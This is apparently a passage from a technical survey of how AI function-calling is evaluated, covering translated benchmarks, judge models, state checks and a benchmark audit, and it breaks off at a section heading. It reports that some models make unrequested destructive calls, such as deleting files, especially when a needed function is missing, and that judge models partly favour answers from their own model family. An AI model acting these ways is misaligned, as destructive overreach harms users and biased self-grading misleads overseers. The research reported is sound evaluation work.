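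After linguists corrected the translations, three leading models' scores rose by 10.9 to 32.7 percentage points, depending on the model and language. GPT-5.4 went from 33.3% to 62.4% in Korean, close to its 66.7% in English. Some of the gain came from adapting questions to local conditions, such as replacing American roads with Korean ones, rather than from removing errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result changed in 67.9% of cases where the linguists had flagged a mismatch between question and answer, compared with 40.6% where they had flagged awkward language. Many tasks had several faults, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each, but they suggest that reviewers should check the stored answers before improving the wording.

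In tests with a simulated phone or shop, the request, the stored data and the reference call must all use the same words. If the request is for "leche de avena" but the shop's catalogue lists "bebida de avena", a model may search correctly and find nothing. *BabelArena* treats Chinese text left untranslated in a tool's results as a fault in the benchmark. To avoid such mismatches in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) first translated the contents of the simulated apps, leaving identifiers and timestamps unchanged. They then made a table of recurring names and terms from these translations and applied it to the requests and reference actions.

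Errors still got through. One English request concerned events whose titles began with "Research", but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions used words for job titles. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all three English runs but none of the runs in those languages.

Caciolai and colleagues traced the causes of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to estimate how much such errors matter. They attributed 55% of the gap between English and the ten other languages to the model, 35% to translation and 10% to faulty checking. Human reviewers agreed with the assigned cause in 128 of 140 sampled cases. Where the model never succeeded in the other language, they traced 59% of the failures to translation, compared with 12% where it succeeded on some runs. An evaluator with little review time should therefore start with the tasks that a model passes in English but fails on every run in translation.

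## Using a language model to judge the calls

No list of acceptable values can cover every wording of free text. If a user asks a phone to "tell Ana I'm running late", the message could be "I'm running late", "Running a bit late, sorry!" or one of many other wordings. A judge model can read the request and the message and decide whether the message does what the user asked. Developers also use judges when nobody has written a reference call, for example to check an assistant's calls before they run.

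A judge that receives a reference call only has to decide whether the candidate model's call means the same thing. Without a reference, it has to work out the right call from the conversation and the schema. That is nearly the same task the candidate model had, so the judge can make the same mistakes.

### PluginEval's judge

Xu and colleagues give the judge, GPT-5.2, the user's request, the candidate's calls and the reference calls. The reference is the only standard. The judge may use the request to interpret what a value means, but it may not add requirements, or pass a call just because it looks plausible. It works in three stages:

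1. It aligns the tools by matching function names exactly. A name that appears on only one side is a tool selection error.
2. It filters the arguments. If either of two matching calls has no arguments, it skips the pair.
3. It compares the meaning of the remaining arguments and returns 0 or 1 with a short justification. Aliases, different formats and numbers written as text can all pass. Dates are stricter, so a range of several days does not match a single day.

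If the reference has "oat milk" and a quantity of 2, this judge should accept a call that has "Oat Milk" and gives the quantity as the text "2", which BFCL's type check would reject. The second stage may be a weak point. If the candidate calls add_to_cart with no arguments, the judge skips the pair, and Xu and colleagues do not explain whether a skipped pair counts as a success or a failure. An ordinary schema check would catch the missing item.

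Three people reviewed 300 of the judge's verdicts. The table shows how many each reviewer agreed with.

| Judge's verdict | Checked | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 95 | 99 | 95 |
| Argument error | 100 | 93 | 92 | 88 |
| Missed call | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Spurious call | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All | 300 | 288 (96.0%) | 291 (97.0%) | 283 (94.3%) |

The full agreement on missed and spurious calls is unsurprising, since a program could find most of them by comparing names. Agreement was between 91.5% and 95.5% on the 200 verdicts that depended on argument values.

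These rates allow a rough estimate of how much the judge's errors change a model's score. Claude Opus 4.6 got 67.6% of the positive requests right according to the judge. If 1% to 5% of those verdicts were false acceptances, they raised its score by 0.7 to 3.4 points. If 7% to 12% of its argument errors were false rejections, they lowered it by 1.3 to 2.2 points. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, and they would change a ranking only if the judge erred more often on some models than on others. The human check has no breakdown by model, so it can't show whether this happened.

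### Judges without a reference

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on tool calls with and without the reference. Five models planned calls for 3,808 artificial business tasks, each written in easy, medium and hard versions. The judges gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for function choice, argument structure, order and coverage of the request. Verma and colleagues then measured how closely these marks matched those of a rule-based scorer that had the reference.

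Without the reference, the judges' average agreement with the scorer on the hard requests was between 77.9% and 79.7%. The smallest judge, with 20 billion parameters, did almost as well as GPT-5.4. Combining all six judges' marks did not beat the best single judge.

The prompt may be part of the reason, because it made full marks the default when there was no reference. A judge of any size that always gave full marks would have an agreement score equal to the candidate's average mark. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, agreement rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest candidates but by at most one point for the other three. They conclude that task difficulty is the main limit for capable candidates.

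The reference did not help every judge. With it, the open-weight model QwQ-32B reached 83.4% on hard requests. But across all difficulty levels, the reference lowered GPT-5.4's agreement with the scorer by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9 points. Verma and colleagues think these two judges were too strict about calls in a different but equivalent order. That can't be the whole explanation, because the scorer also compares the order of calls with the reference, position by position.

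The scorer checks argument names but not values, so a judge could do well on this benchmark even if it can't distinguish between values such as "oat milk" and "almond milk".

### Where a correct value comes from

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, studied values directly. Their judges receive one proposed value at a time and return a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. Ma and colleagues sorted the values by where they came from, using text-matching rules:

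| Source of the value | Example |
|---|---|
| In view | The user says "oat milk" and the value is "oat milk" |
| Cut from view | A product code from an earlier search result, in a part that the judge does not receive |
| Reformatted | The user says "March 5, 2027" and the value is "2027-03-05" |
| Default | The user mentions no quantity and the value is 1 |
| No source found | The user says "on foot" and the value is "walking" |

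The second row exists because judges often receive a shortened conversation. Ma and colleagues kept the last few steps and cut each tool result to 1,000 characters, reasoning that deployed agents shorten their histories in similar ways.

They tested seven judges. CLM and Jev are built to return a probability rather than text, and the other five are open-weight language models with up to 27 billion parameters. The values came from three benchmarks with known correct calls. FC-RewardBench pairs correct answers to single-turn BFCL requests with wrong calls that real models made. ComplexFuncBench has multi-step tasks with long tool results, and its wrong calls also came from real models. FinTrace covers financial queries, and Ma and colleagues made its wrong calls by changing one argument in each correct call.

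Judges use very different parts of the scale. To accept 80% of the correct values in ComplexFuncBench, Qwen3-8B needed a threshold of 0.002 and CLM one of 0.631. Ma and colleagues therefore gave each judge its own threshold on each benchmark, set so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. They then calculated what they call the derivation gap:

gap = (share of correct values in view that the judge accepts) − (share of correct values from another source that it accepts)

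The table gives the gap in percentage points for the most relevant source in each benchmark.

| Judge | Default (FC-RewardBench) | Cut from view (ComplexFuncBench) | No source found (FinTrace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 31.9 | 66.6 | 28.3 |
| Jev | 20.3 | 59.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 76.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.4 | 74.9 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.0 | 57.1 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 56.0 | 23.5 |
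| Mistral-7B | 50.5 | 80.5 | 32.5 |

The middle column is easy to explain, since a judge can hardly confirm a product code it never received. The result for defaults is more surprising. Nothing was cut from those requests, and the schema in the judge's input stated the default, yet Qwen3.8-27B accepted only 50.5% of correct defaults, compared with 86.6% of correct values in view. Defaults were correct about as often as values in view (77% and 75% in the test). In FinTrace, only 45% of the values with no source were correct, compared with 97.5% of those in view, so the judges' lower acceptance of values with no source was partly justified there.

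Exact match often rejects calls that omit a default value, whereas these judges tend to reject calls that include one. For "add oat milk to my cart", a model that includes a quantity of 1 could therefore score higher under exact match and lower under a judge than a model that omits it.

### Hiding the source

Ma and colleagues measure how well a judge separates correct values from wrong ones with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct value gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

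AUROC = P(correct scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Suppose two correct values score 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct value scores higher in three of the four pairs of one correct and one wrong value, so AUROC is 75 on a scale of 0 to 100. Random scores give 50 on average, and a result below 50 means the judge tends to score wrong values higher than correct ones. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but it can hide the derivation gap, because lowering the scores of all default values by the same amount leaves their order unchanged.

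Ma and colleagues then took 257 requests from FC-RewardBench and moved one correct value from each into the result of an invented earlier call, which listed eight saved items. They reworded the request to identify the right item by a feature that no other item had. In one version the right item came second in the list, and in the other it came last, beyond the 1,000 characters that the judge received. In both versions the judge received the first item, which contained a wrong value.

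The four judges in this test had AUROCs between 91.9 and 99.9 when they could see the right item. When it was hidden, AUROC fell to between 39.8 and 49.0. When the hidden correct value was compared only with the visible wrong value, AUROC was between 26.7 and 39.9, so the judges usually preferred the wrong one. They could not have known the correct value, but a careful judge could have noticed that the visible item lacked the feature named in the request.

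### Writing down the expected value

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DeRef, uses another model to write a reference for the judge. They used Qwen3.8-27B in their tests. This model is given the full history, the schema and the name of the function the candidate called, but not the values the candidate proposed. For each argument, it writes the expected value and its source in at most three sentences, or writes that the history does not determine a value. The judge receives this note along with its usual shortened input.

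On the test with hidden sources, the notes raised AUROC to between 98.4 and 99.6. Three of the judges did just as well with the full history instead, so that test shows only that the missing text mattered. On ordinary data, the notes worked better than the full history. For Qwen3.8-27B on ComplexFuncBench, AUROC was 78.9 with the shortened input, 85.5 with the full history and 95.1 with the notes. The notes improved all four judges on all three benchmarks.

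The notes also reduced the gap for defaults, from 36.0 points to 12.1 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 31.9 to 3.8 for CLM. Repeating the schema's default in the judge's input had made little difference, but a note that the default applied to this request often led the judge to accept the default. The notes hardly reduced the gap for FinTrace values with no source.

It matters that the model writing the notes does not see the proposed value. Ma and colleagues also tried searching the history for the candidate's value and showing the judge the passages containing it. This made wrong values look better supported, since a wrong value may well appear somewhere in a long conversation. Three of the four judges accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values, while the fourth, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only two.

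### When the reference is wrong

The judge can repeat mistakes made by the model that writes these notes. To measure this, Ma and colleagues took notes that named the correct value and changed only that value to a wrong one. In one case, a user wanted an alarm for "5 in the afternoon". The altered note gave the expected value as 15:00 but still quoted the user's words. Qwen3.8-27B's score for the correct 17:00 fell from 0.99 to 0.0005, and its score for 15:00 rose from 0.0003 to 0.99.

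The alarm is an extreme case, since all four judges reversed both verdicts in only 14 of 749 cases. But the average effect was also large on the two benchmarks with errors made by real models. Depending on the judge and benchmark, the acceptance rate fell by 15 to 57 points for correct values and rose by 20 to 58 points for wrong ones. On FinTrace, the judges usually still rejected the wrong values, perhaps because its artificial errors were easier to spot.

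Such mistakes also occurred without tampering. For 8.2% of the wrong values in FC-RewardBench, the note named that wrong value as the expected one. The rate was 1.1% for ComplexFuncBench and 0.4% for FinTrace. Another model had already got the FC-RewardBench requests wrong, so ordinary requests would probably give a lower rate. Still, two models sometimes made the same mistake, and the judge would then tend to approve it. Ma and colleagues recommend keeping the notes for reviewers and sending high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that does not rely on the judge.

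Other research has found judges that ignore a wrong reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen judges factual questions with deliberately wrong reference answers and told them to grade by those references. Many judges rejected answers that matched the reference. On science questions with a randomly substituted answer, Qwen3-30B's grading accuracy fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. The accuracy of a version that reasons before answering fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%, and GPT-5's fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. The problem almost disappeared when the substituted answer was the one the judge would have given.

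The two results are compatible if judges depart from a reference mainly when it contradicts something they learned firmly in training. A model has learned plenty of chemistry but nothing about which product code a particular shop uses, so judges will probably follow the reference for most argument values. They may still depart from a correct reference that looks odd, for example when a shop's schema uses an unusual code for a well-known product.

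Lee and colleagues count a judge as correct when it follows the reference, even if the reference is false. In Ma and colleagues' test, following a false reference causes false acceptances. Telling a judge to follow its reference more strictly would help with the failure Lee and colleagues found, but it would also make the judge more likely to be misled by a false reference.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a correct reference helps when it states the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many acceptable answers. For a quantity or a phone number, the judge should receive the reference value. For the message to Ana, a list of what the message must convey may work better than a sample text, because the judge could treat a harmless difference from the sample as an error.

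A judge can also write its own answer before it grades. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), this helps when the judge's answer is right, but a wrong answer acts as a faulty reference and may lead the judge to reject correct answers. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a reference that the judge wrote from its own shortened input raised AUROC by at most three points.

### Judges that favour their own family

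A judge may prefer its own calls because they are better, so a measure of bias has to account for quality. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of older open-weight models chose between pairs of written answers by other models, some from the judge's own family. How much more often a judge picked its own family's answers than the others mostly reflected how good each family's answers were. This measure made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look unbiased.

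Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge:

bias towards family *f* = (support for *f* from its own judge) − (average support for *f* from the other judges)

Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The bias was 7.6 points for both and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. The order of the answers was a bigger problem, since 55.4% of verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places.

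Judging one call at a time avoids the order problem but not necessarily a judge's bias toward its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this bias with criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained no commas. For criteria that an answer had failed, they calculated how many times as often a judge wrongly passed its own answers as those of unrelated models. On instruction-following tasks, this ratio was slightly above 1 for most judges, but only two of the twelve results were statistically significant. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers. However, 97% of its verdicts on those tasks were correct, so the high ratio concerns a small share of them. A panel of judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove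 it.

Only some models show the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hardly at all in older Claude models, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. One explanation is that judges favour text that is predictable to them. In Awuni and colleagues' data, answers from a judge's own model family were more predictable to it.

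Most of this research concerns prose, where style can influence a judge more than it can in a short function call. Verma and colleagues provide some evidence on tool calls, because they used GPT-5.4 as both a candidate and a judge. They found that it had no overall preference for its own calls, but it scored itself too highly on putting them in the right order. In PluginEval, GPT-5.2 judged GPT-5.4, a related model. Any bias towards GPT-5.4 was too small to keep it from coming last.

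### When the rival is also the judge

An evaluator might compare a small model with a large one and also use the large one as the judge. If the judge has a reliable reference call for every request, any bias toward its own calls may have little effect on the scores. For example, suppose both models get 900 of 1,000 requests right, and the judge passes every correct call, 10% of the small model's wrong calls and 15% of its own. The small model then scores 91.0% and the large one 91.5%, a gap that matters only if the evaluator treats half a point as a real difference.

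Without a reference, a judge can rank the models in the wrong order. Take the earlier example of two models that agreed on 900 of 1,000 requests, and suppose the small model was the one that was right on 30 more requests. If the large model judges all the calls and interprets each request as it did the first time, it accepts all of its own calls and only the small model's calls that match them. The large model then scores 100% and the small one 90%, the reverse of their true order, because the score measures agreement with the large model.

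A real judge would do somewhat better, because seeing a different answer can expose its own mistake. But the evaluator can't tell how often that happened without checking the calls another way. The same problem arises if the large model writes the reference and an unrelated model judges the calls, since judges tend to follow the reference they're given.

It is safer to choose the judge and the model that writes references from families that are not in the comparison. If every strong judge is related to one of the candidates, the evaluator can have people review a separate sample of verdicts for each candidate. Xu and colleagues' check of 300 verdicts could be adapted to do this with little extra work. The reviewers should not know which model made each call, and the sample should include both accepted and rejected calls, because a biased judge may accept a related model's incorrect calls.

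## Checking whether the user got what they asked for

Suppose a phone's screen brightness is at 80 and its owner says, "make the screen half as bright". The right level is 40, but a model that takes "half" to mean 50% brightness might call `set_brightness(level=50)`. That call uses the right function and a permitted value, so an evaluator can spot the mistake only by knowing that the screen was at 80.

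A stored reference call of `set_brightness(level=40)` would catch the error, but it is correct only for a phone that starts at 80. Matching against it would also reject other ways of reaching 40. If the phone had a `dim_screen(by)` function, a model could lower the level by 40 in one call or by 20 in each of two calls. AST matching can accept several values for one argument, but it still requires a particular function and a fixed number of calls.

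### How a state check works

A state check compares results instead of calls. For the brightness request, it has four steps:

1. Set up two copies of a simulated phone in the same starting state, with the brightness at 80 and an empty shopping cart.
2. Run the candidate model's calls on one copy.
3. Run the reference calls on the other copy.
4. Compare the two copies and accept the candidate's answer if they match.

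Let run(*s*, *c*) be the state after the calls *c* run from the state *s*. With a starting state *s*₀, candidate calls *c* and reference calls *c*\*, the evaluator accepts if

run(*s*₀, *c*) = run(*s*₀, *c*\*)

The table compares this rule with matching against the single call `set_brightness(level=40)`.

| Candidate's calls | Result | Call matching | State check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `set_brightness(level=40)` | Brightness 40 | Accept | Accept |
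| `set_brightness(level=50)` | Brightness 50 | Reject | Reject |
| `dim_screen(by=40)` | Brightness 40 | Reject | Accept |
| `set_brightness(level=60)`, then `set_brightness(level=40)` | Brightness 40 | Reject | Accept |
| `set_brightness(level=40)`, then `add_to_cart(item="oat milk")` | Brightness 40, milk in the cart | Reject | Reject |

The state check rejects the last answer only because it compares the phone's entire state. An evaluator can instead test only a condition such as "brightness is 40", which is simpler but would accept the answer despite the oat milk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses such conditions for its telecom tasks, for example that a customer's phone has service again.

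Some differences between the copies, such as the time, don't matter, so the evaluator has to choose what to compare. The simulator also has to model every consequence the evaluator wants to check. In BFCL's simulated trading account, placing an order does not reduce the balance, so a state check can't use the balance to detect an order the user could not afford.

Building a simulator takes work, so some developers use language models instead. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), one model simulates the tools and another judges the final state. This method can be used for services that nobody has built a database for, but it reintroduces the risk that the judge makes mistakes.

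### BFCL's longer conversations

A state check can miss a failure when the user asks a question. Answering "How bright is my screen?" should change nothing on the phone, so a model that makes no call still leaves it in the right state. BFCL therefore also checks what the functions returned.

The multi-turn part of BFCL has 200 basic conversations, each with several user messages, and three variants of each conversation. The functions belong to eight simulated services, including a file system, a messaging app and a car. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, describe the checker from its code. After each turn, it runs the model's calls and the reference calls on separate copies of the services. The turn passes if it meets two conditions:

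- Every service has the same public state as its reference copy.
- Every result that the reference calls returned in that turn also appears among the results of the model's calls so far, in any order.

Checking after every turn catches errors that a single check at the end would miss. If a user asks for a brightness of 40 and later asks for 60, the final state doesn't show whether the model ever set it to 40.

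The condition on results makes BFCL less flexible than a pure state check. If the reference calls read the current brightness before changing it, a model that already knew the level and skipped that call would fail. The condition also covers only what functions return, so a model could look up the right price, tell the user a different one and still pass.

The "public" state also leaves some things out, such as the file system's current folder. If a model moves to the wrong folder, the checker won't detect this unless a later call goes wrong as a result.

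### A shop assistant and its customer

BFCL's user messages are fixed in advance, but in τ²-bench a language model plays the customer and responds to the assistant. The retail version has 115 tasks in a simulated shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The assistant has six functions for looking things up and seven for making changes, and it must follow a written policy.

These conversations can go many ways, so the evaluator checks the result only at the end. This method comes from τ-bench, in which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) compared the final database with a goal state they had specified for each task. τ²-bench keeps this comparison and also checks whether the assistant gave the customer certain information. A retail task succeeds only if it passes both checks, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026).

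A customer might ask an assistant to cancel an order and state the refund amount. If the assistant cancels the order but doesn't state the amount, it passes the database check and fails the communication check. The results are reversed if it states the correct amount but doesn't cancel the order.

In the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark, Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, GPT-5 completed 82.5% of the retail tasks, close to the 81.6% on the official leaderboard. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

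A customer also needs the assistant to work every time. Yao and colleagues measured this by repeating each task and counting how often a model succeeded in every run. In 2024, GPT-4o completed less than half of the tasks in a single run, and on retail tasks it succeeded in all eight runs less than 25% of the time.

The simulated customer can also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% for the retail customer, including 12% critical errors. If the customer asks for the wrong product, an assistant that follows the request may leave the database in the wrong state. The rates were lower, at 16% and 6%, in the telecom tasks, where the customer operates a simulated phone whose state limits what the customer can do and report.

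### Users who leave things out or change their minds

*HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this behaviour on phones, built by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the phone maker OPPO. They analysed anonymised user logs and found that 76% of requests were shorter than ten tokens. They wrote conversations in which a user starts with an incomplete request and supplies the rest when asked. The functions cover 60 categories of phone app.

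HammerBench compares calls, not states, but it does so throughout the conversation. After each user message, the model has to write a call containing what the user has said so far and leave the rest blank. Wang and colleagues then measure two kinds of error in the argument names:

- The parameter hallucination rate, or rate of invented arguments, measures how often the model fills in an argument that should be blank.
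- The parameter missing rate measures how often it leaves out an argument that should be there.

When asked "Help me find a mail", one model searched for the word "mail" and requested ten results, although the user had specified neither a search term nor a number of results. The table shows both rates, in percent, at the start and end of conversations in which the assistant asked for one detail at a time. All of these models are now old.

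| Model | Invented: start | Invented: end | Missing: start | Missing: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 11.0 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 15.2 | 1.6 | 22.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 52.5 | 18.1 | 2.9 | 7.0 |

The rate of invented arguments fell for all ten models in the study as the user supplied more information. Wang and colleagues conclude that incomplete requests lead models to invent more, which is probably true, but the test's design also accounts for some of the drop. At the start, most arguments should be blank, so a model has many chances to invent one and few to omit one. By the end, the user has supplied more arguments, which leaves fewer to invent and more to omit, and the rate of missing arguments rose for nine of the ten models.

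HammerBench also has users who correct themselves. One user, asked which train they had booked, said G123, then apologised and said D789. The model wrote a call to change the booking from D789 to G123 instead of treating D789 as a correction. In another conversation, a user got directions from People's Square to an airport and then asked for a different destination. The model wrote a new call with the new destination but no starting point. A navigation app might accept this call and start from the user's current location.

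GPT-4o handled corrections less well after the final call than before it. Wang and colleagues measured its progress rate, the share of a conversation's turns that a model completes before its first error. When users changed a value before the final call, the rate was 68.7%, about the same as in matching conversations without a change (67.9%). When they changed a value after the call, the rate was 56.5%, compared with 68.5% without a change.

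Other users drop their request and ask for something unrelated. The model passes if it stops working on the old request, whether or not it then does what the user now wants. GPT-4o passed in 76.2% of cases and Hammer2.1-7b, a small model trained for function calling, in 94.7%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed conversations limit what they can test. If a model asks a sensible question that the script doesn't contain, nobody answers it.

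### The right state and the wrong conduct

Suppose a user asks an assistant to correct a spelling mistake in a file, and the assistant deletes the file and creates a new one with the correct text. The final state is right, but if the second step had failed, the user would have lost the file. Kovalenko and Redchych cite deleting and recreating a file as behaviour that BFCL doesn't penalise. Texting the wrong person and then deleting the message could also go unpenalised if the simulator keeps no trace of deleted messages.

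CAREFUL-Bench, released in November 2026, adds a record of such conduct to BFCL's multi-turn tests. To classify the 128 functions by their effects, Kovalenko and Redchych first ran each one in BFCL's simulators and compared the state before and after. They classified a function as a read if it never changed anything and as a write otherwise. They also ran each write twice to find out whether repeating it had a further effect, as sending the same message again would.

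Deciding whether a write is destructive takes judgement. The definition covers deleting or overwriting data, reaching other people, moving money and acting in the physical world. The two researchers and two Claude models labelled the functions separately, and a function counts as destructive if any of the four labelled it that way. Of the 49 write functions, 24 counted as destructive.

A program then replays a model's calls and compares them with the reference calls. Among other things, it counts:

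- unrequested destructive calls, which are those beyond the ones in the reference
- repeated writes that have a further effect
- repeated reads when nothing has changed in between
- destructive calls that the user did not confirm.

The safety score counts conversations that pass BFCL's own check and contain no repeated writes or unrequested destructive calls. Extra reads and missing confirmations do not affect this score. The table gives percentage scores for five of the 13 models on the 200 basic conversations.

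| Model | BFCL score | Safety score | Unrequested destructive calls | Reads beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 | 62.5 | 48 | 67 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5 | 68.5 | 17 | 104 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 17 | 459 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 | 54.5 | 24 | 423 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 46.5 | 30 | 224 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B has the highest BFCL score but loses 14.5 points under the safety rules, which puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 ahead. The order of the 11 open-weight models barely changes, so the safety score is more useful for showing how a model behaves than for ranking models.

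Both Claude models made far more extra reads than the other models in the table. This may be a good habit, since a model asked to halve the brightness has to find out the current level. Neither repeated a read when nothing had changed, whereas Falcon3-3B did so 334 times. Extra reads make a task slower and more expensive, because the model reprocesses the whole conversation at each step. Across the open-weight models, steps that contained only unnecessary calls used between 2% and 28% of the input tokens.

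Models behaved worse when BFCL withheld a function they needed. Kovalenko and Redchych saw models call a destructive function in place of the missing one. Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 unrequested destructive calls in these conversations, and its score dropped from 72.0% to 50.0% under the safety rules.

The safety score depends more on the reference calls than a state check does. If the reference moves a file with one call and the model copies it and deletes the original, both reach the same state, but the deletion counts as unrequested. This is partly justified, because deleting the original after a failed copy would lose the file. But a model can also lose points for using different calls that the user would have been happy with.

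The counts also depend on whose labels the program uses. Across all four types of conversation, it counted 70 unrequested destructive calls by Claude Haiku 5.5 with one annotator's labels and 201 with the final labels. The ranking of models hardly changed, so it is more reliable than any single count.

### Asking before acting

A careful assistant might ask "Shall I delete the file?" before deleting it. In BFCL, a model that does this fails the turn, because the scripted user never answers and the model has made no call. Kovalenko and Redchych found that in 322 of the 734 turns in the basic conversations, the reference contains a destructive call with no request for confirmation before it.

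They added a simple simulated user that replies to the model. It agrees to a proposed action if the reference contains the same function, refuses other destructive actions, and repeats the original request if the model asks for clarification. Because it checks only the function and not its arguments, it would also agree to deleting the wrong file.

With this user, Claude Haiku 5.5's average BFCL score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. Most of the benefit came from clarifying questions. The models that rarely asked questions gained almost nothing, and two that did ask failed to improve because they often did not act on the answers. Haiku completed only six of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call with the user's permission for every such call, and no other model did better.

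That figure makes the problem look worse than it is because it gives the same weight to cases where confirmation matters a lot and cases where it matters little. A user who says "delete the old report" has already given permission, and many people would find it annoying to be asked to confirm. Confirmation matters more when the user hasn't named the action, or when a mistake would do serious harm.

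Kovalenko and Redchych also added labels such as "destructive" to the function descriptions, but this made no measurable difference to any of the eight models tested. They did not tell the models to use the labels, so explicit instructions might work better.

### Automatic scores and people's ratings

*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, May 2026) compared task completion with what people thought of the assistant. In the study, 776 people each talked to one of seven voice assistants for up to ten minutes. About 40% of the conversations involved tool calling, with 40 scenarios adapted from BFCL. Five of these scenarios were about shopping and only one was about smart-home control, so the study provides little evidence about how well the assistants control a home.

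Each scenario has a starting state, lists of required and forbidden actions, and an expected final state. A program measured what share of the checkable steps the assistant completed. Afterwards, the participants rated the assistant from 1 to 6. The table gives the averages for the tool-calling conversations.

| Assistant | Steps completed | Rated effectiveness | Overall satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
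| GPT-4o audio | 67.7% | 4.77 | 4.80 |
| GPT-4o mini with separate speech models | 64.1% | 4.64 | 4.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 4.34 | 4.43 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 55.7% | 3.80 | 3.52 |
| Voxtral Small | 44.0% | 2.91 | 3.03 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 36.6% | 3.93 | 3.73 |
| Ultravox | 30.1% | 2.58 | 2.50 |

The share of steps completed had a correlation of 0.87 with satisfaction and 0.85 with rated effectiveness, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. These correlations are strong but come from only seven assistants, so the approximate 95% confidence interval for the 0.87 is wide, from 0.34 to 0.98.

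Participants could also see the program's verdicts in a panel that tracked the assistant's progress through the required actions, and they received an extra dollar for completing the task. The panel and the payment may have pushed their ratings towards the automatic score. If so, the correlation would be lower for people using an assistant at home.

Even so, the two measures sometimes diverged. GPT-4o mini audio completed 19 percentage points more of the steps than Qwen3-Omni, but people were slightly less satisfied with it. The difference in satisfaction is small enough to be due to chance, but the model didn't get a better rating for completing more steps. Gan and colleagues attribute such cases to the quality of the interaction.

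Comments from all 776 conversations, including those without tools, support this explanation. Of the 621 people who expressed dissatisfaction or suggested an improvement, 42.8% mentioned robotic or unnatural speech, 23.7% a failure to carry out the task and 23.0% slow responses. Only 6.9% complained that the assistant had not confirmed something or shown its progress, and four people mentioned unintended or premature actions. The participants knew nothing they ordered or sent was real, so they had less reason to worry about a wrong action than they would with their own phone and money.

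## How often reference calls and scoring methods are wrong

Any method of scoring function calls can reject a correct result or accept a wrong one. To measure how often a benchmark makes these errors, people have to read the full record of what a model did, decide whether it succeeded, and compare their verdict with the official one. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) did this for four tool-calling benchmarks in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*.

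### The July 2026 audit

Three expert reviewers read the records of 496 tasks, including the user's request, the calls, the tools' output and the final reply. Their verdict differed from the official one on 92 tasks (18.5%).

LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas rely on a judge model, while BFCL and τ²-bench mostly use fixed rules and state checks. The first two benchmarks use tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to other software. The last column of the table gives an approximate 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts.

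| Benchmark | Model tested | Tasks | Wrong verdicts | Error rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% | 6–17% |
| MCP-Atlas | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% | 8–22% |
| BFCL v4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% | 15–26% |
| LiveMCPBench | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% | 22–40% |

τ²-bench did clearly better than LiveMCPBench, but the difference between MCP-Atlas and BFCL could be chance. The audit does not settle whether rules or judges are more reliable. Together, the two rule-based benchmarks were wrong on 16% of tasks and the two that use judges on 22%, and the best and worst judge-based results are far apart.

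Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks. The checker marked the model as failing 25 of them, 20 because the simulated system ended in a different state from the reference copy. In some of these, the model really had failed, for example by never taking a required action. In others, the states differed only in punctuation or in something irrelevant to the request, or the checker stopped before the model could correct an earlier mistake.

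### A correct total and a missing return

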